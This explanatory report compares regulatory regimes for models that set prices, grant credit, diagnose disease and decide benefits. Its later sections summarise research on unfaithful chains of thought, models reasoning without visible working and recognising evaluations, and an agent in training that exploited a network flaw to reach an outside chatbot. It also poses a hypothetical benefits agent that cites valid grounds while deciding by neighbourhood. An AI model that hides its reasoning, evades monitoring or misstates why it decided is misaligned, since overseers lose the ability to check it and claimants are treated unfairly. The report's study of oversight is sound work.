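The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because of its disparate impact. The CFPB said the amendments clarify the statute's obligations, but *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, says the rule guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement.

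A refused applicant can still find out which factors counted against her. But if those factors lead the lender to refuse one racial group far more often than others, that gap alone no longer violates Regulation B. Colorado and New York, by contrast, have been telling insurers to look for such gaps.

### Medical devices and clinical performance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, though many low-risk devices need no review. The review route depends on how risky and how new the device is, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains. Most companies use the *510(k)* route, showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *De novo* review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and *premarket approval* is for the riskiest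 devices.

By June 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*. Makers mainly have to show that a device is safe and works for its intended use. A company whose network finds lung disease in scans reports how often the network is right. It doesn't have to explain why each pattern in a scan should indicate disease, whereas an insurer explains why people who recently moved should have more accidents.

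This makes more sense for a diagnosis than for a price. Researchers can compare the network's answer for each patient with the conclusion of a panel of specialists, but an insurer can't check an individual price that way. If it estimates that a driver has a 5 percent chance of a claim this year, neither a claim nor a year without one shows that the estimate was wrong. The insurer can check only the averages of large groups, so a regulator has more reason to ask how it arrived at each factor.

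Explanation can determine whether the FDA reviews software at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption.

Average performance can also hide poor results for some patients, and the public often can't check whether it does. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices from 2024. Only 73 summaries gave the sex of the patients in the data, and 26 gave their race or ethnicity. The companies may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain.

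### Approving changes in advance

Companies generally lock a medical neural network after the FDA authorizes it, so it doesn't keep learning from new patients. But its performance can still decline as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because that isn't a reportable event.

A company that retrains the network may need a new review each time. To avoid this, it can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. Congress allowed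 such plans for all types of device, not only those with AI.

Fibresolve, a device with such a plan, helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without surgery. The FDA authorized the plan along with the device through de novo review. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan and an update the company made under it.

The plan listed the types of change the company could make and set out a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it identifies, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The company also had to check that the new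 version was not inferior to the old one for subgroups of patients.

Suppose a plan like this requires a sensitivity of at least 65 percent and a specificity of at least 85 percent. In a test on 100 people with the disease and 100 without it, the old version correctly identifies 70 of those with the disease and 90 of those without it. After retraining, the network correctly identifies 80 of each. It finds more disease and gets the same total right, but its specificity is now too low, so the company can't release it under the plan. Checking the network against these minimums doesn't require anyone to understand how it changed.

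Some plans allow a lot to change. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes the plan for SleepStageML, Beacon Biosignals' software, which identifies sleep stages from recordings of brain activity. The company may modify the machine learning model and the steps that prepare the signal, check its quality and process the output. Apple's plan for its irregular heart rhythm software defines a "region of potential changes" and the tests for showing that a new version is equivalent to the earlier one. When a plan lets the company replace the whole model, patients depend almost entirely on the quality of the tests.

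Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission. Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had a plan, and 15 of those were in radiology.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to every industry. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, many medical devices, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act doesn't list car or home insurance pricing as high-risk, though the NAIC's lists of questions cover both.

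The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A life insurer that builds its own pricing model is both. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act's text with the latest amendments marked. These are the duties most relevant to explanation:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Describing the system's general logic, main design choices, data, tests and limits, and keeping the documents for 10 years |
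| Logging | Provider and deployer | Automatically recording events while the system runs, and generally keeping the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Provider and deployer | Making sure that people understand the system's limits and can override or stop it |
| Explaining a decision | Deployer | Telling an affected person, on request, what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

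Officials do not review these documents before a credit or insurance system goes into use. The provider assesses its own system, declares that it complies and enters it in an EU database. Authorities can demand the documents later. If a medical device already needs an outside body's approval under EU device law, that body assesses the device's AI as part of the approval process.

A provider's account of the system's general logic is less detailed than a rate filing. It should cover the design choices and the relevance of different parameters, but the Act doesn't require a rational explanation for each variable or a way to recompute every price. The logs might not help with an old complaint either. If a customer questions a price after three years, a company that kept its logs for only six months may be unable to show which inputs the system used. (Banks and insurers may have to keep them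 longer under financial law.)

The Act does make it easier to test for discrimination. US insurers often have to estimate race from names and addresses, but EU companies can use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and done under strict safeguards. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU extended it to companies that deploy those systems, and to companies that provide or use other AI systems.

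If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, it must assess the system again. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception, similar to the FDA's plans, for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented during the first assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how precise those definitions must be. For a credit or insurance system, the provider judges its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorizing it.

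### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for AI used in credit, life insurance and health insurance, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states were behind in setting up the bodies to supervise and assess these systems.

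For systems already in use before the new date, the duties apply only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A life insurer that starts using a model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely by leaving the model unchanged. This gives insurers a reason to keep an outdated model instead of replacing it with a better one.

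It is unclear whether the right to an explanation has taken effect. The amendment postpones three sections of the Act, none of which contains this right. Obligations that the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), so the right would apply from August 2, 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that none of its systems is high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right against it before then.

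The Act may not cover some pricing models. The European Commission's guidelines exclude certain systems based on long-established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, from the definition of AI. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) has pointed out that the boundary between GLMs and AI systems is unclear. If GLMs are outside the definition, a life insurer could avoid all these duties by using one. By contrast, the NAIC's draft supplement on insurers' AI counts GLMs as machine learning.

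### What European supervisors expect for car and home insurance

EU law generally bars member states from requiring non-life insurers to get approval for their premium scales or report them routinely, except as part of general price controls. A European supervisor may therefore never see the model behind a car insurance price unless it asks.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the national supervisors, published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* on August 6, 2025. The opinion covers insurers' AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. It explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI and creates no new requirements. EIOPA expects more from insurers when a system could have a larger effect on customers or the company's finances.

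EIOPA expects insurers to be able to meaningfully explain their AI systems' results. An insurer can choose a readable model, or keep its traditional model and use a complex one only to challenge and improve it. It can also use Shapley values and similar methods if it documents and addresses their assumptions and limits. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works. A customer who asks should get a simple explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

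The opinion makes an exception for networks that process images, video or text. If an insurer can't fully explain such a network and has no suitable alternative, it can compensate with other measures, such as better data governance, stronger guardrails or more human oversight. For example, an insurer might send an inspector whenever its network rates a roof as poor. This would protect homeowners from mistakes, but a supervisor still wouldn't know what the network responds to. The insurer should have to show that it has no suitable alternative, because otherwise it could use the exception to avoid explaining its network.

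EIOPA asks for better records than some of the US checklists do. It says insurers should keep enough information about their data and methods to make a model reproducible. An annex gives examples of what to keep, including the code and, for high-impact systems, the training data, settings and random seeds. An insurer with all of these could rebuild a boosted model years later. The annex isn't binding, though, and an insurer that finds the task too burdensome can look for another way to keep its model auditable.

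EIOPA repeats an example about proxies from the European Commission. Insurers in the EU may not charge men and women different prices. They may still charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive such cars, because engine power plausibly affects accidents. But they may not set car insurance prices by the driver's height or weight, which mostly indicate the driver's sex. A US regulator could use a rational explanation to draw the same distinction.

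### A refused phone contract

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also gives individuals in the EU rights that don't depend on the AI Act's dates. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on one of these rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025.

A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company argued that this was a trade secret. It told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

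An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, but CK still got no further information. When she tried to enforce the judgment, another court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

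This would have been something like a rate filing for one person, since CK could have recomputed her score from the formula and her own data. The Court of Justice, however, held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data in a way that lets her understand and contest the result. The court ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated.

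The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, suppose applicants get 45 points instead of 20 if they use less than 30 percent of their card limits. The lender could tell the refused applicant that she would have passed, with 205 points, if she had used less than 30 percent. This is more useful than the US notice, which must name the factor but not the amount.

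Such a statement is also easy to test, even for a neural network. Someone with access to the system can change the one input, run the system again and see whether the answer changes. But any of several changes might have reversed a refusal, and the company can choose which to mention. It could tell the applicant about her card debt and leave out a factor she would have found easier to challenge, such as her address.

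The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule was incompatible with EU law because it generally denied access whenever that would reveal a trade secret. As with Florida's hurricane models, officials can examine secret material that the public can't. In Florida they do this before insurers use the model, while in the EU they do it only after someone has asked for an explanation and the company has objected.

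The ruling applies to decisions that are fully automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect. A credit company can be covered even if its client makes the final decision, because the Court held in 2023 that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An EU insurer that automatically refuses customers could face the same duty, even for car insurance.

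### The regimes side by side

| Rules | What the company submits | Who receives it | Before or after use | What it has to explain | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US insurance rate filings (car and home) | The rating plan and supporting material about the model | State insurance department | Before or after, depending on the state | Data, methods, why variables predict losses, and effects on customers | It files the new prices |
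| US bank model guidance | Nothing routinely; it keeps its own documents | Federal supervisors, during examinations | The bank normally validates before use; supervisors may look later | Design, limits and performance | It decides whether to validate again |
| US credit refusals | A notice of reasons | The refused applicant | After the decision | The main factors behind that refusal | It files nothing, but new notices must fit the new model |
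| US medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | FDA | Before sale, unless exempt | Intended use and performance | It may need a new review, unless an authorized plan covers the change |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A declaration and a database entry, with technical documentation on request | Authorities, and an outside body for some products | Before use, once the duties apply | General logic, data, tests and limits; the system's role in a decision | It repeats the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it defined the change in advance |
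| EIOPA opinion, other insurance AI | Nothing routinely; it keeps its own records | National supervisors, on request | Usually after | The whole system to supervisors; its influence on a decision to customers | It tests and monitors the system, with no new filing |
| GDPR, automated decisions | An explanation on request | The affected person; an authority or court if the company claims secrecy | After the decision | The procedure and principles it applied to that person's data | It explains the version that made the decision |

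## Which filing requirements could apply to other AI systems

Rate filings work partly because of what insurers predict. A car insurance price is a single number based on a fixed list of characteristics, such as age and mileage. State law sets a standard for that number, so the insurer knows what its explanation has to show. Claims over the next several years show whether the predictions were right on average. The insurer keeps the same version of its model until it files a new one, which an official can refuse in many states. If a price was too high, the insurer can usually refund the difference.

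Few other AI systems meet all seven of these conditions. Here are three invented examples. A mortgage lender uses a neural network to score the condition of a house from photographs, and the score is one of ten factors in a points table that decides who gets a loan. A hospital uses a neural network to find lung cancer in chest scans. A government agency decides claims for disability benefits using a *language-model agent*, a program that combines a chatbot-style model with tools such as database searches. The agent processes each claimant's form and medical letters, looks up government records, approves or refuses the claim, and writes the decision letter.

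| Condition | Mortgage photo score | Diagnostic network | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of inputs | Yes, apart from what the photographs show | One type of scan | No, claimants can send anything |
| One numeric output | Yes | Yes, a probability of cancer | No, a decision and a letter |
| Legal standard | Specific reasons for a refusal | Safety and effectiveness | The benefit's eligibility rules |
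| Later data to check predictions | Defaults, but only on loans the lender made | Biopsies and later diagnoses | Mostly appeals |
| Fixed version | If the lender doesn't update it | Usually | Only if the model's supplier agrees |
| Regulator able to refuse | Usually not before use | Yes, the FDA | Only if the law creates one |
| Refundable errors | Partly, since the house may be gone | No | Back payments, after months without money |

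The next table shows how far each insurance requirement carries over to these systems.

| Requirement | Mortgage photo score | Diagnostic network | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Substitute: records of what the agency added, plus tests |
| Input dictionary | Unchanged, except for the photographs | Substitute: a specification for scans | Substitute: permitted sources and a log |
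| Rational explanation | Unchanged for the score as a whole | Fails; accuracy tests replace it | Fails; checkable grounds and tests replace it |
| Reproducibility | Substitute: replay | Substitute: replay | Substitute: repeated replay |
| Comparison with the old model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Substitute: comparison with caseworkers |
| Impact analysis | Unchanged | Substitute: errors by patient group | Unchanged |
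| Appeal | Unchanged | Fails for patients it wrongly clears; follow-up replaces it | Unchanged, if a person decides it |
| Notice of changes | Unchanged | Substitute: pre-approved changes | Substitute: pre-approved changes |

### Data and inputs

The lender and the hospital's supplier can answer an insurance regulator's questions about data with little adjustment. The lender can state who took the photographs, who labeled them and how often the labelers agreed. The supplier can list the hospitals and scanners that produced its training data and explain how specialists confirmed each cancer.

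The benefits agency can't do the same, because another company trained its language model on too much text to list document by document. The agency can still document what it added, such as the agent's instructions, any example claims and the databases the agent can search. For everything else, it has to test how the agent behaves.

A data dictionary works for nine of the lender's ten factors. The photographs need a specification instead, such as a minimum resolution and a maximum age of six months. The hospital's supplier can specify which scanners, settings and patients the network is suitable for, and its software can reject scans that don't meet the specification.

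No such specification is possible for the agent, because a claimant might attach a landlord's letter that mentions her religion or her sister's illness. The agency can restrict which sources the agent searches and log every document it opens. The log would show that the agent opened the letter, but not whether the letter affected the decision.

### Grounds and causes

The lender can write a rational explanation for its photo score much as an insurer would, by saying that a house in poor condition sells for less if the borrower defaults. The hospital's supplier may be unable to explain why a faint pattern in a scan indicates cancer, but doctors can check the network's answer with a biopsy.

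The benefits agent seems to solve the problem by writing its own reasons. Suppose it writes in a refusal letter that the claimant has $10,400 in savings and the limit is $10,000. An official can look up the limit and check the bank statement. If both figures are correct, the agency has a valid ground for the refusal, however the agent reached its decision.

But the ground stated in a letter may not be the cause of the decision. Suppose the agent overlooks small excesses for most claimants but enforces the limit strictly in one neighborhood. Every letter would be accurate, yet the agency would be treating people unequally. Officials could discover this only by comparing claims from different neighborhoods.

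### Why a model's reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, can leave out information that the model used, so it may not be a complete record of how the model decided. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether the written reasoning was faithful and found that it sometimes wasn't.

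Researchers had some reassuring news in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had trouble controlling what went into their reasoning. A model that can't leave something out when told to would also find it hard to hide. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that the available methods of oversight largely worked, but that they depended on properties that might not last. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release.)

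AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that those properties were weakening by December. In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning on request, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

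Comparing someone's savings with a limit takes far less work than solving the math problems in the tests. An agent could therefore decide a simple claim before writing any reasoning, and then write an argument for its decision. The tests don't show how often this happens in practice, because they used math problems and explicit instructions.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase the model's control over the reasoning it does write. The researchers called their measures imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

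Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The quantity behind the reward is *mutual information*:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought, $C$. The method helped all three of the tested models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models with undamaged reasoning.

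This would be useful to someone monitoring an agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's explanation is true. If an agent refuses half of all claims, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Suppose its stated reasoning always ends with either "savings over the limit, so refuse" or "all conditions met, so approve". A reader could predict every decision from this, so the reasoning would provide the full bit even if the agent actually decided by neighborhood.

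The benefits agency could therefore look into a claim when the agent's chain of thought is strange, but it shouldn't take a sensible chain of thought as proof that the agent followed the rules.

### Testing the task itself

The agency can get better evidence by using a set of its own disability claims to test the language model, because the model's score on a general benchmark is a poor guide to how it will handle them.

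The agency could start with 1,000 closed claims, remove the outcomes, and have three experienced caseworkers decide each one independently. They would discuss the claims they disagreed on and set aside any that the rules don't settle. The agency would then run the agent on the rest and count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, because they harm different people.

Even a perfect result leaves room for a lot of errors. If the agent makes no wrongful refusals on 300 valid claims, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, since

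$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

At that rate, an agency with 100,000 valid claims a year would wrongly refuse 1,000 people.

The agency can also test whether an irrelevant fact affects decisions by changing only that fact. Suppose it takes 500 claims, replaces the claimant's neighborhood in each, and finds that 25 decisions change. Language models usually give somewhat random outputs, so the agency also needs to run the original claims twice. If 10 decisions differ between those two runs, chance accounts for about 10 of the 25 changes, and the neighborhood probably accounts for the rest.

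Models that recognize a test are a problem here too. In 96 percent of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. The safest test would use live claims. For a few months, caseworkers could make every decision while the agent processed the same claims, so its output would not affect anyone's benefits.

### Replaying a decision

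An outsider can recompute a GLM's price from a few pages of tables. For a neural network, the practical substitute is to keep the system and run it again:

1. The operator archives the weights, code and settings of each version.
2. For every decision, the system records the version, the random seed and the exact inputs, including any photograph as the network received it after resizing.
3. If someone disputes a decision, an examiner loads that version, enters the recorded inputs and checks that the answer is the same.
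4. The examiner then changes one input at a time to see what would have reversed the answer.

The first three steps show whether the operator used the version it claims to have used. The fourth can give the person affected a reason that doesn't depend on a heat map or on an explanation the model generates.

Replaying an agent is harder. The government records it searched may have changed since, so the examiner has to supply the search results from the log instead of letting the agent search again. Small rounding differences between computers can also change one word of the agent's reasoning and therefore everything after it.

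If an exact replay isn't possible, the examiner can run the claim through the agent 100 times. A result is stable, though not necessarily correct, if the agent refuses the claim 97 times. If it refuses only 55 times, it might well have approved the claim on another day, and a caseworker should decide instead.

An agency that rents its model over the internet doesn't have the weights, and the supplier may retire the version the agency used within a year or two. The contract would need to require the supplier to keep a copy of that version for as long as claimants can appeal.

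### Limiting what a component can do

An insurer can cap a network's correction at 10 percent of the GLM premium, and the lender can similarly cap the photo score in its points table. Suppose an applicant needs 200 points and the photo score can add or subtract at most 10. Anyone with at least 210 points from the other factors gets the loan whatever the photographs show, and anyone with fewer than 190 doesn't. If 12 percent of applicants fall between those limits, even a completely broken network could change the result only for them.

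The cap protects individuals less in lending than in insurance. An overcharged insurance customer loses at most 10 percent of the premium, but an applicant with 205 points could lose a house because the network subtracted 6 points. The lender could have a person inspect the photographs whenever the score decides the outcome.

A limit can also apply in only one direction. The hospital could let the network move a patient up the queue for a radiologist but never remove anyone from it. The benefits agency could let the agent approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the agent proposed to refuse 40 percent of claims, caseworkers would still have to examine 40,000 out of every 100,000, which would limit the agency's savings.

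Caseworkers under that pressure might confirm whatever the agent proposes. The agency can measure this by adding some refusals it knows to be wrong to the cases they review. If the caseworkers catch only 30 out of 100, their review adds little protection.

### Who gains and who loses

An insurer recalculates its current customers' premiums under a new plan before using it. The lender can do the same with last year's applications, and the agency can run closed claims through the agent. Both should count the decisions that change as well as the totals. Suppose caseworkers and the agent each approve 600 of the same 1,000 claims, but the agent refuses 80 that the caseworkers approved and approves 80 that they refused. The total is unchanged, but 160 claims get a different decision.

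The lender can compare the networks behind its old and new photo scores on the same houses. The agency has no old model, so it has to compare the agent with its caseworkers, who also make mistakes. For the 160 claims where the agent and the caseworkers gave different answers, a panel could decide who was right without knowing which answer came from the agent.

The hospital needs to know how many cancers each version misses and how many healthy patients have biopsies because of it, with separate figures for each sex, age group and type of scanner. A count of changed results is less useful to the hospital, because a change may be an improvement.

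### People who never appeal

Appeals work for the lender much as they do for roof scores, since a refused applicant can send new photographs and ask for another decision. Appeals can also work for benefits, as long as the person who hears them looks at the original documents instead of the agent's summary.

But appeals reveal only some of the errors. A patient whom the network wrongly clears has no reason to complain until the cancer causes symptoms. If the agency refuses 10,000 people, perhaps 500 appeal and 200 win. The agency might conclude that 2 percent of its refusals were wrong. If it then finds 24 mistakes in a random sample of 300 refusals, the rate is closer to 8 percent. That would mean about 800 wrongful refusals, including about 600 that no appeal corrected.

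*Outcome monitoring* means repeating such checks regularly after a system goes into use. An insurer already collects much of the data for this, because customers file claims whether their premiums are low or high. The hospital can check which of the patients it cleared were diagnosed with cancer within the next year or two.

The lender has no repayment data on applicants it rejected, so if the photo score wrongly lowers some people's points, the lender can't detect the mistake from its records. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff, say 50 out of 1,000, and track their payments. It would probably lose some money on these loans, but it would learn whether the cutoff was in the right place.

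### Changes that need no new approval

An insurer files a new pricing model with the state. The lender could do the same with its photo score. A supplier that updates a language model every few months would need a faster procedure, such as the plans through which the FDA approves a range of changes to a medical device in advance.

The agency's plan might allow it to replace the language model if the new version has a wrongful refusal rate of no more than 2 percent on the test set, changes no more than 3 percent of decisions and doesn't raise any group's wrongful refusal rate by more than one percentage point. Changes to the agent's instructions would have to pass the same tests, because a single sentence can alter thousands of decisions. Giving the agent access to a new database, or letting it refuse claims without a caseworker, would be outside the plan and need new approval.

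These tests lose their value if a supplier can keep trying. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submits 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

This is the same problem as testing 1,000 variables and reporting the best one. Whoever approves the plan should keep the test claims secret, replace them regularly and record every attempt.

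### The case for approval before use

All of these checks could take place after a system goes into use, but some people want companies to pass them first. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed requiring a federal agency's approval for certain algorithms before anyone could sell them. A company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that it had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

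Tutt doubted that courts could deal with the harm after it occurred. If a hiring algorithm favors one group, the cause might be a programmer's typo, biased training data or chance. Responsibility may also be hard to assign, since one company can write the code, another supply the data, and a third provide the person who confirms the results.

Tutt compared algorithms to drugs, whose effects can also be hard to predict or explain. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug caused erections. A regulator can still judge a drug by its results in trials, and the same approach suits the diagnostic network.

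Tutt suggested that the agency could sort algorithms by complexity, from fixed instructions (Type 0) to algorithms that improve themselves (Type 4), and exempt all but the most opaque, complex and dangerous from review. Danger needs to be assessed separately from complexity, because a fixed rule that wrongly ended 5,000 people's benefits would still be Type 0. Insurers have to file simple formulas as well as complicated ones.

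Tutt also gave sample performance standards, which show where advance approval can work. One would require 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even if a test fleet had no fatal accidents at all, it would have to drive $m$ hundred million miles, where

$$e^{-1.13m} = 0.05, \qquad m \approx 2.65$$

Driving 265 million miles would take a fleet of 100 cars more than seven years, even if they averaged 40 miles an hour day and night. Another sample standard would prohibit a hiring algorithm from underrepresenting any protected class by more than 20 percent among the applicants it favors, which a regulator could check quickly with past applications. Advance testing can therefore catch common errors, but rare ones will appear only in use.

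Later proposals have gone beyond a single agency to include licenses for powerful systems, government-approved audits and a global regulator, according to R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, which opposes them. Some developers also want more regulation. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. These evaluations would amount to approval only if someone could block a model's deployment because of the results.

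### The case against

Delaying approval can do harm. If a diagnostic network would find 20 cancers a month that radiologists miss, a six-month review would leave 120 patients without an early diagnosis. If the network would instead cause radiologists to miss 20 cancers a month, the same review would protect 120 patients. The review is therefore worth the delay only if it reliably distinguishes helpful networks from harmful ones, and a quick test on well-chosen scans might do that better than six months of correspondence.

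Reviewers are also scarce. State insurance departments already ration expert help with pricing models, most of which are generalized linear models. An agency that had to approve every chatbot and photo-scoring system would either develop a long backlog or approve systems that nobody had examined properly.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that a regime like the FDA's could lead to "check-box certification" and to *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The benefits agency's supplier could submit 300 pages about its policies without including any test the agent could have failed. A regulator can reduce this risk by running its own tests on benefits claims the supplier has never seen.

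These objections are strongest for the mortgage score, since the lender can limit its effect, rerun its decisions and correct many of its mistakes. They are weaker for the diagnostic network, because a refund can't make up for a missed cancer and a test on a few thousand scans can reveal most of the network's serious faults.

Approving the benefits agent in stages would make more sense than making a single decision, because each stage would provide evidence that no document could supply in advance. The agent could first run in parallel with caseworkers, then approve claims by itself, and refuse them by itself only if the earlier results justified it.

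### Safety cases that developers require of themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI models have started to write *safety cases*, which resemble filings. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

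In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behavior as they become more capable.

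OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on November 18, describes the reviews that a model must pass. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to public release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

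In some ways, OpenAI's reviews go further than a rate filing. An insurer explains a finished pricing model, while these reviews begin before OpenAI's staff can use a model in their ordinary work. They also cover safeguards such as monitoring and isolation from the internet. These safeguards matter because OpenAI doesn't yet think it can rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm during research.

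OpenAI has also acted on what its monitoring found. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking 3 minutes later. However, stopping the job took two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

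However, the evidence behind the safety cases may get weaker. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on reading models' chains of thought for this. The same study predicts that this will become harder as models improve. A safety case that was sound for one model could therefore fail for its successor, even if the company kept every safeguard in place.

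The main difference from insurance is that OpenAI itself sets the standard for a safety case and judges whether it has met that standard. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Some of the company's other safety documents are written to address legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match requirements in California and the EU, but it said some of its internal practices go beyond them.

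Outsiders can examine part of this work. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from four research organizations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms were much narrower than Altman had promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and those from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

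Florida's hurricane model reviewers also work under rules that protect a company's secrets, but they can inspect the code. A developer whose model fails the review can't sell it for use in rate filings. NPR's account of the OpenAI program mentions no comparable power to stop a release.
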